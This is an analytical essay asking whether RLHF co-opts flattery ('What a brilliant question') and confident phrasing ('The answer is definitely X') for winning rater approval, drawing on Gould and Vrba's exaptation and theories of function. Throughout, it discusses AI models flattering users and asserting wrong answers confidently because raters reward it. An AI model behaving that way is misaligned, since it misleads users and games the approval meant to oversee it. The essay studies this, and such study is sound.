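# Flattery and confident phrasing co-opted for rater approval: exaptation in language models trained with human feedback

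## How models acquire human-like phrasing, and what exaptation means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they tend to praise the user's question, reassure anxious users and state their answers very confidently. Researchers call agreement, praise or deference sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts or the quality of a user's work support. Models learn these phrases from text that people wrote. Later in training, developers reward answers that human judges approve of, so phrases that please the judges can become more common. In evolutionary biology, an exaptation is a trait that now serves a use for which selection did not originally shape it. The comparison with language models raises the questions of whether praise and confidence acquire a new, deceptive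 function once they win approval, and whether that function replaces the old one.

The examples throughout are "What a brilliant question" for flattery and "The answer is definitely X" for confident phrasing. Either can be appropriate, since some questions are brilliant and some answers are certain. Training changes how often a model produces these phrases and in which conversations.

### What each phase of training rewards

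A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two broad stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content to produce a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model for use.

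Pretraining rewards only prediction. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable, whether or not the document is true, kind or useful. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this still produces human-like phrasing. The next line of a forum thread depends on who is writing it, so a model that predicts the line well must in some way represent the writer's goals, style and personality. In the paper's example, a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David, who secretly wants the job himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, a model needs some understanding of what David wants and how people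 behave when they want it.

After pretraining, the base model gives "What a brilliant question" some probability where human speakers tended to say it, such as after an interviewer's question in a transcript, and almost none in the middle of a tax form. "The answer is definitely X" becomes likely where a human writer would have been definite. The prediction objective does not link this wording to whether the model itself has X right.

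A base model is also bad at conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

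Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for most of that difference in format. Developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict them token by token. Success is measured as in pretraining, but the text is a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. In the classic case, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. SFT trains the model to imitate these answers, so it becomes more likely to open with "What a brilliant question" if the contractors often did, and less likely if they usually went straight to the answer. Readers' reactions to the phrase affect training only through the contractors' own idea of a good answer.

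Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people called raters rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train their reward model and 31,000 for the last step, which used the reward model's scores instead of human labels. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to the version it started from, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

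Judged by raters' preferences, the method works. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

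Lambert contrasts SFT, which trains a model to imitate a given text one token at a time, with RLHF, which works on whole responses and shows the model which are better and which to avoid. Lambert credits RLHF with the warm, engaging manner that people now expect of assistants, and illustrates it with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other is supportive and first calls the panic a normal reaction. A rater choosing between them would decide partly on tone.

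Suppose that raters comparing two answers of equal substance slightly more often pick the one that opens with "What a brilliant question". The reward model will learn to score that opening a little higher, and training against the reward model will then make the opening more common, even after dull questions. Suppose also that raters who cannot check X prefer "The answer is definitely X" to "The answer is probably X". The language model will then use the definite wording more often, including when its answer is wrong. Whether raters have these preferences is an empirical question, but the mechanism needs only a small, consistent preference.

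Current practice doesn't always follow three steps in order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers in production keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process than to a single pass. Answers can also be judged by software instead of people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the training of OLMo 3, an openly documented model. Its training starts with SFT, followed by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged 125,000 of those pairs, and a heuristic judged another 125,000. A last phase rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Judge models can pass on their own biases, which could include a preference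 for flattery if they were trained on human ratings.

### Whether later training adds phrasing or amplifies it

The comparison with exaptation requires that the phrasing existed before approval acted on it, and studies of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks make that plausible. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports experiments on small models, of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch on a known mixture of mathematical texts. Reinforcement learning then amplified one pattern from the mixture while the others collapsed. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews related findings that a model does better after reinforcement learning when given only a few attempts at a problem, but the base model often catches up when given many, so it could already produce successful answers.

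Lambert calls this the elicitation view of post-training and doubts that it will hold for the strongest models, whose developers use ever more computing power for reinforcement learning. That doubt is strongest for long chains of mathematical reasoning, which a base model may rarely or never produce. But any model trained on internet text can produce four words of praise, so the case for amplification is, if anything, easier to make for stock phrases than for reasoning, the subject of these studies.

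Evidence also comes from interpretability research, which can decompose a model's internal activity into features, recurring patterns that tend to go with a recognisable concept. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. The features were strongly active on pretraining text in which people showed those traits, and when the experimenters injected them into the model's activity, the assistant showed the same traits. So an assistant's flattery can come from features that the model learned for representing human flatterers. The experiment shows that these features were available during RLHF, but doesn't establish that RLHF made use of them.

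### Gould and Vrba's terms

The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) introduced the word exaptation in *Exaptation* because they thought biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses without noticing. George Williams had reserved it for features that natural selection built for their current role, while Walter Bock applied it to any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever its history. An example from Darwin shows the difference. The skull bones of young mammals have not yet fused, and the open sutures between them help the animal through the birth canal and may be indispensable there. But young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have the same open sutures. Bock would therefore call the sutures an adaptation for birth, while Williams would say only that they are useful for it.

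Gould and Vrba followed Williams in using "adaptation" only for a feature that selection built for its current role. They coined "exaptation" for what Williams had left unnamed, a feature that evolved for some other use, or for no use at all, and that organisms later co-opted for its current role. "Aptation" covers both. They also kept a distinction of Williams's that bears directly on deceptive phrasing: "Adaptations have functions; exaptations have effects." Easing birth is an effect of the open sutures, not their function, because selection for easing birth did not produce them.

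Feathers are the standard example of exaptation. In a scenario that Gould and Vrba used without vouching for its truth, feathers first evolved to keep an animal warm. Larger feathers on the arms then evolved because they helped it catch insects, and those feathered arms later proved usable for flight. At each step, an adaptation for one role became an exaptation for another. The black heron of Africa also uses its wings to fish. It stands in shallow water and spreads them into a canopy, and the shade lets it see the fish. The wings appear no different from those of related herons that do not hunt this way, so they are an exaptation for shading. The posture has its own basis in the bird's nerves and muscles, and Gould and Vrba count it as an adaptation for fishing.

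Gould and Vrba's analysis of the heron would apply to any co-opted trait. A structure that takes on a new role will probably not suit it perfectly, so selection goes on to modify it. Gould and Vrba call these modifications secondary adaptations, and feathers acquired many of them for flight. In their terms, co-option alone gives a trait a new effect but not a new function. Only what selection has reshaped for the new role has that function. (Philosophers who define a trait's function by the effect that explains its persistence under selection can draw the line elsewhere.) Suppose "What a brilliant question" was already in a model's repertoire before RLHF. If RLHF left its use unchanged, the phrase would only have the effect of pleasing raters. A change that made it please them better, such as moving it to the front of nearly every answer, would be a candidate for a function.

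A trait can take on a new role and keep its old one. Gould and Vrba include "adaptations whose original function continues but which may be coopted for an additional role" among the raw materials of evolution. Under one hypothesis they discuss, bone began as a store of phosphate and later came to support the body. In living vertebrates it still does both. A claim that a new role has replaced the old one therefore needs evidence beyond that for co-option.

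Gould and Vrba cared most about features that had no use when they first arose. The external genitals of the female spotted hyena look almost exactly like the male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, concluded that the female's organs must have evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba thought the organs were more likely a by-product of the high levels of male hormones that made the females large and dominant, and were only later used in the ceremony. They cited a 1979 study that found similar levels of these hormones in male and female spotted hyenas, but much lower levels in females than in males in two related species whose females have no such organs. They granted that the reverse could be true, but objected that Kruuk had inferred the organs' origin directly from their present use.

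Biologists also call such by-products spandrels, after the roughly triangular spaces left over when a builder sets a round arch under a ceiling. Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word from architecture in 1979. In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould (1997) again distinguished the causes of a feature's origin from its present usefulness.

Not all biologists think the term is needed. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, objects that adaptation always works on existing structures. On this view, a penguin's wing, which selection modified from a flying wing, is an adaptation for swimming like any other. This seems right for penguins, but only because selection modified the wing. If selection has greatly reshaped a trait, its history hardly affects what it is now for, but calling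 a little-changed trait an adaptation to its new role credits selection with work it did not do. The distinction between adaptation and exaptation is useful for phrasing under RLHF because the amount of reshaping is in dispute.

Gould and Vrba also said that the discovery of a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle the case of feathers. Palaeontologists have since found such dinosaurs, and Live Science's *Exaptation* reports that the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly. Language model researchers are better placed than palaeontologists because the ancestor of a tuned model is its base model, which anyone can run and observe if the developer releases it.

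### Selection in training

When these terms are applied to language models, the trait is the model's disposition to use a phrase such as "What a brilliant question" in a certain kind of context, such as the opening of a reply to a user's question. A single use of the phrase is an event in one conversation and does not persist beyond it. In philosophy, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) already describes training in terms of dispositions and holds that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations.

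Variation comes from sampling. A model that answers the same prompt eight times will give eight somewhat different answers, and perhaps two will open with praise. Selection comes from the reward, which is higher for some answers than for others. Retention comes from updating the weights, which makes answers like the higher-reward ones more probable.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make this mapping exact. They treat each pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population, and a training step as a change in how common each member is. The average level of a trait such as sycophancy rises when the answers that display it become more probable. If no answer displays a trait, reweighting the answers cannot make it more common, however much the reward would favour it. A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur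 in answers that are rewarded for something else. For example, raters may like thorough answers, and thorough answers may happen to open with a compliment. Philosophers of biology would then say that there was selection *of* the compliment but selection *for* thoroughness.

The analogy with biological exaptation is loose in several places. Answers do not reproduce. The training algorithm directly edits a single set of weights, so a change that makes praise more likely after questions about physics may also make it more likely after questions about cooking, even if only the former is rewarded. Biological inheritance links traits too, but hardly on this scale. The unit of selection is also uncertain. If Marks and colleagues are right that post-training mainly refines a single character, the Assistant, raters may be selecting a warm and self-assured character who tends to use both flattery and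 confident phrasing.

RLHF also resembles breeding more than natural selection, since people set up the rewards on purpose. But breeding can produce traits that the breeder didn't select for. Soubki and colleagues give the example of silver foxes, which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959 for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes had floppy ears and spotted coats. Training can likewise produce flattery even if no developer wanted it.

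Pretraining and SFT fit the idea of selection worst. In both phases, the algorithm moves the model towards text that already exists, which is more like copying than trying out answers and keeping the ones that succeed. One can still say that pretraining shaped the phrase for prediction, in which case RLHF co-opts something like an adaptation. But hardly any pretraining text consists of a user talking to this particular assistant, so a base model that flatters such a user is extending what it learned about human conversation to a new setting. That extension looks more like a spandrel. Gould and Vrba's definition of exaptation covers both cases, so the argument doesn't depend on which one is right.

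The order of events can also be unclear. Developers run RLHF repeatedly, and recent web text includes the output of earlier assistants. A new base model may therefore have learned some of its flattery, before any RLHF of its own, from models that raters had already shaped.

The claim that RLHF co-opted flattery and confident phrasing for deception depends on the answers to three questions. The first is whether the phrasing existed before RLHF. If a model never opened with "What a brilliant question" until raters rewarded it, there was nothing to co-opt, and the phrase is an adaptation to approval. The second is whether approval then selected the phrase. It might have kept its old frequency and contexts, or spread only because it accompanied something raters liked better. The third is whether the phrase won approval by misleading raters. A rater may enjoy a compliment without believing it,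 or may prefer "The answer is definitely X" because X is correct. In both cases, the phrase wins approval for a reason other than a false belief.

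## What flattery and confident phrasing were for before raters rewarded them

RLHF can replace the function of "What a brilliant question" only if the phrase already had one in the base model. It may have kept the function it had for the people who wrote it, such as winning a listener's favour. Its function may instead have been to predict text, since pretraining rewarded nothing else. Or a single phrase may have had no function of its own, in which case RLHF could only give it a first one.

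### Flattery and politeness among people

Social psychologists treat flattery as a form of ingratiation, which is anything people do to make someone like them. Vonk, in *Ingratiation*, credits Edward Jones's 1964 book on the subject with the point that people usually want to be liked so that they can get something else, such as a pay rise or a good grade. Whether an act is ingratiation depends on the motive, so helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you do it because you want to borrow the friend's car later.

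*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) defines flattery as praise, accurate or not, that someone uses to gain liking for personal advantage. It reviews studies in which flatterers gained credibility, job offers, better performance ratings and seats on company boards. Praise is pleasant to hear and makes people feel they owe something in return. It also matches the good opinion most people have of themselves, so they often fail to ask why someone offered it. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. When a rater prefers one answer to another, the preference may reflect either an evaluation of the answer or liking.

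Bystanders are harder to please with flattery because, as Rogers and colleagues explain, they get none of the pleasure of the compliment and tend to suspect the flatterer's motives. A user who presses thumbs-up after an assistant praises their question is the target of the praise, while a contractor who ranks answers to a stranger's question is closer to a bystander. If these findings about people carry over to assistants, flattery should earn more approval from users than from contractors.

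It is less clear whether flattery has to deceive anyone. The philosophers Eylon and Heyd argue in *Flattery* (2008) that it succeeds only if the listener takes it for an honest compliment. Research by Ithai Stern and James Westphal on company directors fits this view. According to Mays, flattery won board appointments only when its target did not recognise it as an attempt to gain a favour. But Scientific American describes even obviously manipulative compliments as remarkably effective. Eylon and Heyd allow for such cases, since people may enjoy being important enough to flatter or sense some real admiration behind the exaggeration. So a compliment's success does not by itself show that the listener believed it.

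Eylon and Heyd also argue that a flatterer's praise conveys no knowledge even when it is true. If a flatterer calls a brilliant question brilliant, the listener learns nothing about the question, because the flatterer would have said the same about a dull one if that had been useful. Likewise, if RLHF makes a model equally likely to praise good and bad questions, the user learns nothing from the praise, even when the question deserves it.

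But much praise is mere politeness. The best-known theory of politeness, by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, starts from "face", a person's need for a public image that others approve of. Chen's *Chinese Politeness* explains that they divide face into negative face, the desire to act without interference, and positive face, the desire for at least some others to find what one wants desirable. Many ordinary acts, such as criticism, threaten face, and speakers soften them. One technique Brown and Levinson list is exaggerating interest, approval or sympathy. Eylon and Heyd hold that mere politeness is conventional and so exempt from the norm of truth, although philosophers can still ask whether a white lie deceives.

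Politeness may also explain where models learned to agree and reassure. Chen reviews research on recorded conversations which found that people agree with an opinion promptly, but disagree after a pause, a "well" or an "I agree, but". The pattern reverses when people criticise themselves, so the expected reply to "I'm so dumb" is a denial. Chen thinks concern for face explains both habits. Other linguists have heavily criticised Brown and Levinson's theory, and some rival theories give more weight to culture, but the evidence for these conversational patterns doesn't depend on which theory is right. A model that learned to predict such conversations would tend to agree with people's opinions and contradict their self-criticism before any rater had seen its answers.

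People therefore always flattered partly to win approval. When RLHF rewards "What a brilliant question" because raters like it, the phrase returns to something close to its old use. The main difference is who benefits. A human flatterer wants a favour, while a model's praise brings a higher reward during training and perhaps a more loyal customer for the developer.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

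Confident phrasing has a different history, which Millikan's (2001) theory of how language forms acquire functions helps to describe. *The Language - Thought Partnership* identifies the function of a word or phrase with whatever it does that explains why people keep using it. Typically it produces a certain response in hearers. Hearers keep responding that way only if the response serves their purposes often enough, as well as the speaker's. Millikan calls a function that sustains both the use and the response a stabilizing function. "Hello!" has one, although it is neither true nor false. The indicative mood, the grammatical form of ordinary statements, has the function of producing true beliefs in hearers.

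The same reasoning applies to "definitely". Hearers have a reason to give "The answer is definitely X" more weight than "The answer is probably X" only if speakers tend to have better grounds when they say "definitely". If people said it at random, hearers would learn to ignore it, and speakers would then have little reason to say it. Hearers still give the word extra weight, which suggests that people's confidence reflects what they know at least some of the time.

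Confident phrasing could be useful without tracking knowledge closely. Millikan points out that a form needs to perform its stabilizing function only in a critical mass of cases, and that the proportion required depends on how much success helps and how much failure harms. The eye-blink reflex is useful even though it may respond more often to harmless things than to objects that would have hit the eye. Similarly, "definitely" could remain useful to hearers even if many speakers bluff.

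Jacob (2015), in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, explains that speakers have a reason to bluff because they benefit from being trusted whether or not what they say is true. Hearers gain from that trust only if the speaker is truthful, and otherwise lose. Dan Sperber and colleagues concluded that human communication would probably not have lasted without epistemic vigilance, their term for the mechanisms people use to judge whom and what to believe. Hearers judge both a speaker's competence on the topic and the speaker's goodwill towards them. Confident wording plausibly makes a speaker seem more competent, and praise more benevolent. If so, a model that has picked up both from human text can produce signs of the qualities that hearers check for.

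Confident wording has social uses too. Chen cites a study of English and Italian medical articles in which writers used hedges, which weaken a claim, and boosters, which strengthen it, to soften threats to readers' face. So some of the confidence in pretraining text reflects the relationship the writer wanted with the reader rather than the strength of the evidence.

Confident phrasing still differs clearly from flattery. If RLHF rewards "The answer is definitely X" whether or not the model is likely to be right, it breaks the connection between "definitely" and knowledge that gave hearers a reason to respond to the word. Rewarding flattery because people like it breaks no such connection, since flattery never depended on what the flatterer knew.

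The contrast is weaker for praise in general. Eylon and Heyd compare flattery to counterfeit money and say that it is to compliments what lying is to assertions. People learn from an honest compliment that someone thinks well of their work, and both sides have reason to keep that practice going. Flattery exploits that practice. RLHF that rewards praise regardless of merit would therefore revive an old misuse of compliments and weaken whatever link the model's praise had with the quality of the question.

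### Prediction as the original function

Successful prediction is a different candidate for the original function. Pretraining rewards only prediction, so successful prediction is the effect that explains the base model's disposition to produce "What a brilliant question". Sceptics about meaning in language models often stress that pretraining rewards only prediction. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) discusses their view that prediction is an intralinguistic task, concerned only with relations among words. Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would plausibly still become good at predicting the next token. That language would contain no flattery or confidence, yet pretraining would reward the model in the same way.

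Prediction is a good description of what pretraining selected for, but it is too general to be the original function of flattery, because it explains the model's recipes and insults equally well. If prediction were the original function, every answer a tuned model gives would involve a change of function, including a true and modest answer to a simple question. It would then be correct that RLHF changed what flattery is for, but we would learn nothing from this about flattery in particular or about deception.

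The possibility that the phrase had no function of its own is harder to dismiss. A base model may have one broad ability, to continue a text as its writer would have, and may produce praise only because some writers praise. The phrase would then be a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense. A single short expression can have a function in a human language, as "Hello!" does, although Millikan remarks that elementary language forms function only in combination with others. The doubt therefore concerns the base model's disposition to produce the phrase. The sycophancy features that Marks and colleagues describe suggest a unit of intermediate size, since a model that reuses one internal pattern for many kinds of flattery has something more specific than a general ability to predict text but broader than a habit of saying four particular words.

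### Whether a model can inherit a human function

The human function remains a candidate only if it can pass from writers to a model. Grindrod argues that meaning, at least, can. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not used the sentence, because the history of those words plays no part in explaining the marks. A bigram model does draw on human text, but it chooses each word based only on the one before it, so it probably doesn't capture the reasons people used a word in a given place. A large language model analyses far more of the context, and so becomes sensitive to the factors that led people to choose the word. The word's stabilizing function therefore helps to explain why the model produces it.

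On Millikan's theory, that is enough for the output to be meaningful, even if the model doesn't intend to communicate. Grindrod accepts that the function explains the output in an unusual way, through a massive analysis of past usage. The model also seems to differ from a bigram model only in degree, since even a bigram model's statistics depend partly on what people use words for. But the argument makes it reasonable to say that "brilliant" in a model's answer means brilliant.

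Inheriting the rhetorical function takes more than copying the words. Millikan distinguishes the function that a type of expression has in the language from the function that a particular utterance gets from its speaker's purpose. When an employee who wants a promotion tells the boss "What a brilliant question", the words have the public function of a compliment, and the employee's ambition gives this utterance a second function. Copying the words can pass on the public function but not the ambition, since a base model has no promotion to seek. The model may represent such a motive in a character, as it must to continue the story of Linda and David, but the motive is then part of the story. By Vonk's test, praise without the motive isn't ingratiation.

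Animal mimics can borrow a signal's meaning without sharing its original purpose. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the flashes with which *Photinus* females answer courting males, and eat the males that come. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, notes that on Millikan's account such a flash does not count as true. It still signals a female ready to mate, but falsely. The predator does not share the purposes the flash serves between *Photinus* males and females, but she has her own purpose of catching prey, which explains why *Photuris* females keep flashing. A base model that imitates a flatterer also borrows a signal, but it gains nothing from doing so.

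Millikan describes an experiment in which smiles serve as a reward and condition a person to blink more often. The person need not notice the change for the learned blinking to have a function. In RLHF, raters' approval could likewise give a model's praise a function, even if the model is unaware of it. Human flatterers also often don't realise that they are ingratiating themselves, according to Vonk. Philosophers who hold a modern-history theory, on which recent selection fixes a trait's function, would find it especially easy to accept that the model's praise has a function. Winning approval would then be a new function of flattery in the model, although humans have long used flattery for this purpose.

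Confident phrasing has an inherited function without any such addition. "Definitely" indicates good grounds by public convention, whatever the speaker's private motives, so Grindrod's argument covers it more easily than it covers ingratiation. Millikan observes that everyday expressions keep their stabilizing functions despite a great deal of misuse and many parasitic uses. "Definitely" would lose its function in English only if people largely stopped treating it as a sign of good grounds. But RLHF could separate a single model's use of "definitely" from its accuracy within one training run, while the model's readers, who learned the word from other people, went on trusting it.

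## Which training phase fixes the function of an output

Even if "definitely" keeps its function in English, a model's disposition to use the word may acquire its own function. That function depends on which part of the model's training counts. Pretraining rewarded the disposition for matching how people write, and RLHF then rewarded it for pleasing raters. Philosophers of biology face the same choice over co-opted traits such as feathers, and their theories of function settle it differently.

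Most of these are selected-effects theories, on which a trait's function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists or persists. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, explains why tying function to history is appealing. The theory separates functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing explains why people have noses. The theory also allows for malfunction. A broken arm still has a function it cannot perform, because function depends on what arms did in the past. The possibility of malfunction matters a great deal for a model's phrasing, because the function of a phrase determines when it fails. If the function of "What a brilliant question" is to please raters, the phrase fails when it annoys someone, but not necessarily when the question is dull.

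Some philosophers use "function" more loosely, for whatever a part contributes to a larger system. In that sense, praise has the function of pleasing users in any model whose praise pleases them, even if no training rewarded it. This sense can't help decide between training phases, because it doesn't depend on a model's history.

### Five theories applied to one compliment

In a simple case, raters slightly prefer answers that open with "What a brilliant question", and RLHF therefore makes that opening much more common. Before RLHF, the model used it roughly where a human writer would have. Pretraining rewarded the model for putting compliments where people put them, so that was the opening's old function. Its candidate new function is winning raters' approval.

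Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, notes that neither Millikan's theory nor Karen Neander's similar theory limits when selection must have happened. Neander defines a trait's function as whatever the trait did that helped its earlier bearers and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. If we replace genes with a model's weights, the compliment has two functions. It matched human usage during pretraining and won approval during RLHF, and both effects help explain why the model now produces it.

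Peter Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory of 1994 counts only recent selection when assigning a function to a trait. One reason is that the earliest selection often favoured an effect we would not now call the trait's function. The organs with which some eels stun their prey may once have only sensed it, and the chemicals that carry signals in our brains may once have carried them between separate organisms. Godfrey-Smith's definition treats a trait as a member of a family whose members copy their properties from earlier ones. The trait has function F if it exists now partly because earlier members succeeded under recent selection by doing F.

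To apply this to the compliment, we can treat the model's disposition at each training step as a member of the family, since each update carries most of it over to the next step. RLHF is the recent past, and the disposition succeeded there by winning approval. Winning approval is therefore its function, and the old function is gone. (Strictly, the definition also requires the trait to be part of a biologically real system. Anyone who applies it to language models has to drop that clause.)

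But RLHF usually rewards more than approval. The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version lowers the reward for an answer if its probability rises far above what the starting model gave it. So the compliment survives partly because raters like it and partly because the starting model, which had learned from human text, would have produced it too. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed further updates on pretraining text into the RLHF phase of InstructGPT, so training continued to favor accurate prediction of that text. Where developers use such methods, recent selection has also favored matching human usage, so even under the modern-history theory the compliment can have both functions, winning approval and matching human usage.

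Schwartz separates two requirements that the modern-history theory combines. On the continuing-usefulness account, selection must have favoured the trait for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and the trait must recently have helped its bearers survive and reproduce by doing F. The recent help doesn't have to involve selection. In the simple case, winning approval meets both requirements. Matching human usage meets the historical one, but whether it meets the other depends on the raters. They would probably find a compliment in the middle of a tax form strange. If compliments win approval only where a person might plausibly have paid one, matching human usage is still useful and remains a function. It stops being one if raters enjoy compliments anywhere.

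David Buller's weak theory requires that earlier examples of the trait contributed to their bearers' fitness by having the effect, and so helped to pass the trait on. It doesn't require selection, so no rival variant needs to have lost out. In the simple case it gives the same result as Millikan's theory, because both effects contributed.

Garson's generalized theory drops the requirement, common to most selected-effects theories, that things must reproduce or get copied to have functions. Garson objects that the brain also selects among synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by keeping some and losing others, although synapses don't copy themselves. He defines a function as any activity that caused a trait to reproduce, or simply to last, better than the alternatives in its population. This suits RLHF, which strengthens one disposition at the expense of others, because a compliment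 in one reply is not obviously a copy of a compliment in an earlier one. Garson's definition doesn't limit how long ago the selection happened, so the output again keeps its old function alongside the new one.

| Theory | What fixes a function | Old function (matching human usage) | New function (winning approval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Selection at any time | Kept | Gained if RLHF favoured the phrase for it |
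| Godfrey-Smith, modern history | Recent selection | Lost, unless RLHF rewarded it too | Gained if RLHF favoured the phrase for it |
| Schwartz, continuing usefulness | Selection at any time and recent usefulness | Kept while it remains useful | Gained if RLHF favoured the phrase for it |
| Buller, weak theory | Past usefulness, without selection | Kept | Gained, in principle even without rival phrasing |
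| Garson, generalized theory | Lasting or reproducing better than alternatives | Kept | Gained if RLHF retained the phrase for it |

On all five theories, RLHF can give the compliment a new function, but on only two can it remove the old one, and then only under certain conditions. The claim that approval adds a function therefore needs much weaker assumptions than the claim that approval replaces one. These verdicts assume that pretraining counts as selection. If it is closer to copying, then on the theories that require selection, the compliment had no function in the base model and got its first from RLHF.

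### Phrasing that RLHF never varied

RLHF may never have made the comparison assumed in the simple case, between answers that contain the compliment and answers that don't. Schwartz points out that selection requires a trait to vary, and the variation to be heritable and to affect fitness. Suppose that a model already opens 99.9% of its replies with a compliment when RLHF begins, and that the training algorithm compares eight answers to each prompt. In about 99.2% of cases, all eight will contain the compliment, so the comparison can't favour or disfavour it. The same is true of a phrase that the model almost never uses, because usually none of the eight answers will contain it.

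The phrase would then survive RLHF only because nothing in that training changed it. Schwartz considers such cases, which the paper calls non-selective maintenance, a serious problem for the modern-history theory. Biologists rarely have the data to show that selection has recently favoured a particular organ for pumping blood. If function depended on recent selection, they could almost never be confident that the organ was a heart. Godfrey-Smith had accepted that if traits persist mainly through inertia, many statements about their functions are false.

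The objection is weaker for language models. Biologists can't observe the past selection of hearts, but a developer who keeps the records of an RLHF run can count how many sampled answers contained the compliment and check whether those answers scored higher than the others. Developers could therefore in principle supply the evidence that the modern-history theory requires, even if they rarely publish it.

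Selection can also use up the variation it needs. Schwartz cites an experiment in which Stearns and Kawecki introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the traits that mattered most to fitness varied least. One explanation is that selection favours genetic arrangements that protect important traits from disruption. RLHF can reduce variation more directly, by making a rewarded compliment so common that hardly any sampled answer lacks it. The compliment would then have spread because raters approved of it, but would later persist through inertia. On Millikan's and Garson's theories, it keeps the function of winning approval. On Schwartz's account, it keeps that function as long as it still helps to win approval. On Godfrey-Smith's version of the modern-history theory, it eventually loses the function, which seems wrong for a phrase that became universal because raters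 liked it.

Buller's theory can give a function to a trait that every individual has, such as the heart, because each animal's heart keeps that animal alive. But reward in RLHF is usually relative. If every answer to a prompt contains the compliment and scores half a point higher because of it, an algorithm that compares those answers with one another makes the same update as it would if raters had ignored the compliment. The compliment therefore persists whether or not raters like it. Even Buller's theory would give it the new function only if approval helped preserve it in some other way, for example because the developer tried several models and released the one that users liked best.

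Variation does not guarantee the right kind of selection either. Schwartz imagines a mutation that makes feathers worse for both flying and keeping a chick warm. If chicks with the mutation die of cold before they ever fly, selection preserves the better feathers for their warmth, not for flight. In a similar case, biologists expected the mouse gene *Syk* to matter for the development of certain immune cells. When they bred mice without a working copy, most died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also has a role in blood vessel development.

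A compliment could persist for reasons as remote as these. The weights that produce it also shape other parts of the model's tone, so a model that stopped complimenting might also become curt, and raters might rate the curt answers lower. There would then be selection of the compliment but not selection for it. To help tell these cases apart, researchers could delete the compliment from finished answers and have raters compare both versions, which would isolate the effect of the words. They could also suppress the internal feature behind the compliment, but, as with disabling *Syk*, a drop in approval might come from the feature's other effects.

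### Recent selection, vestiges and later training

Godfrey-Smith's definition refers to the recent past but doesn't say how long that is. Calendar time is a poor measure for a language model, because a released model's weights can stay the same for as long as anyone runs it. It would be odd if a compliment lost its function merely because the same model had been in use for two years.

Paul Griffiths, who developed another version of the modern-history theory, proposed a better measure. He was interested in how useless traits decay, as when cave animals lose their sight. On his proposal, a period is long enough to matter if enough variants would be expected to arise in it for a useless trait to decay noticeably. This measure counts only opportunities for the trait to disappear. A trait has no such opportunities in a released model whose weights don't change, so the model's last phase of training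 remains its recent past.

How often training can act on a phrase, such as a compliment, depends on how often the model uses it. With one answer to each of InstructGPT's roughly 31,000 prompts, a phrase that appeared in a tenth of answers would come up about 3,100 times, while one that appeared in one answer in 100,000 would probably never come up.

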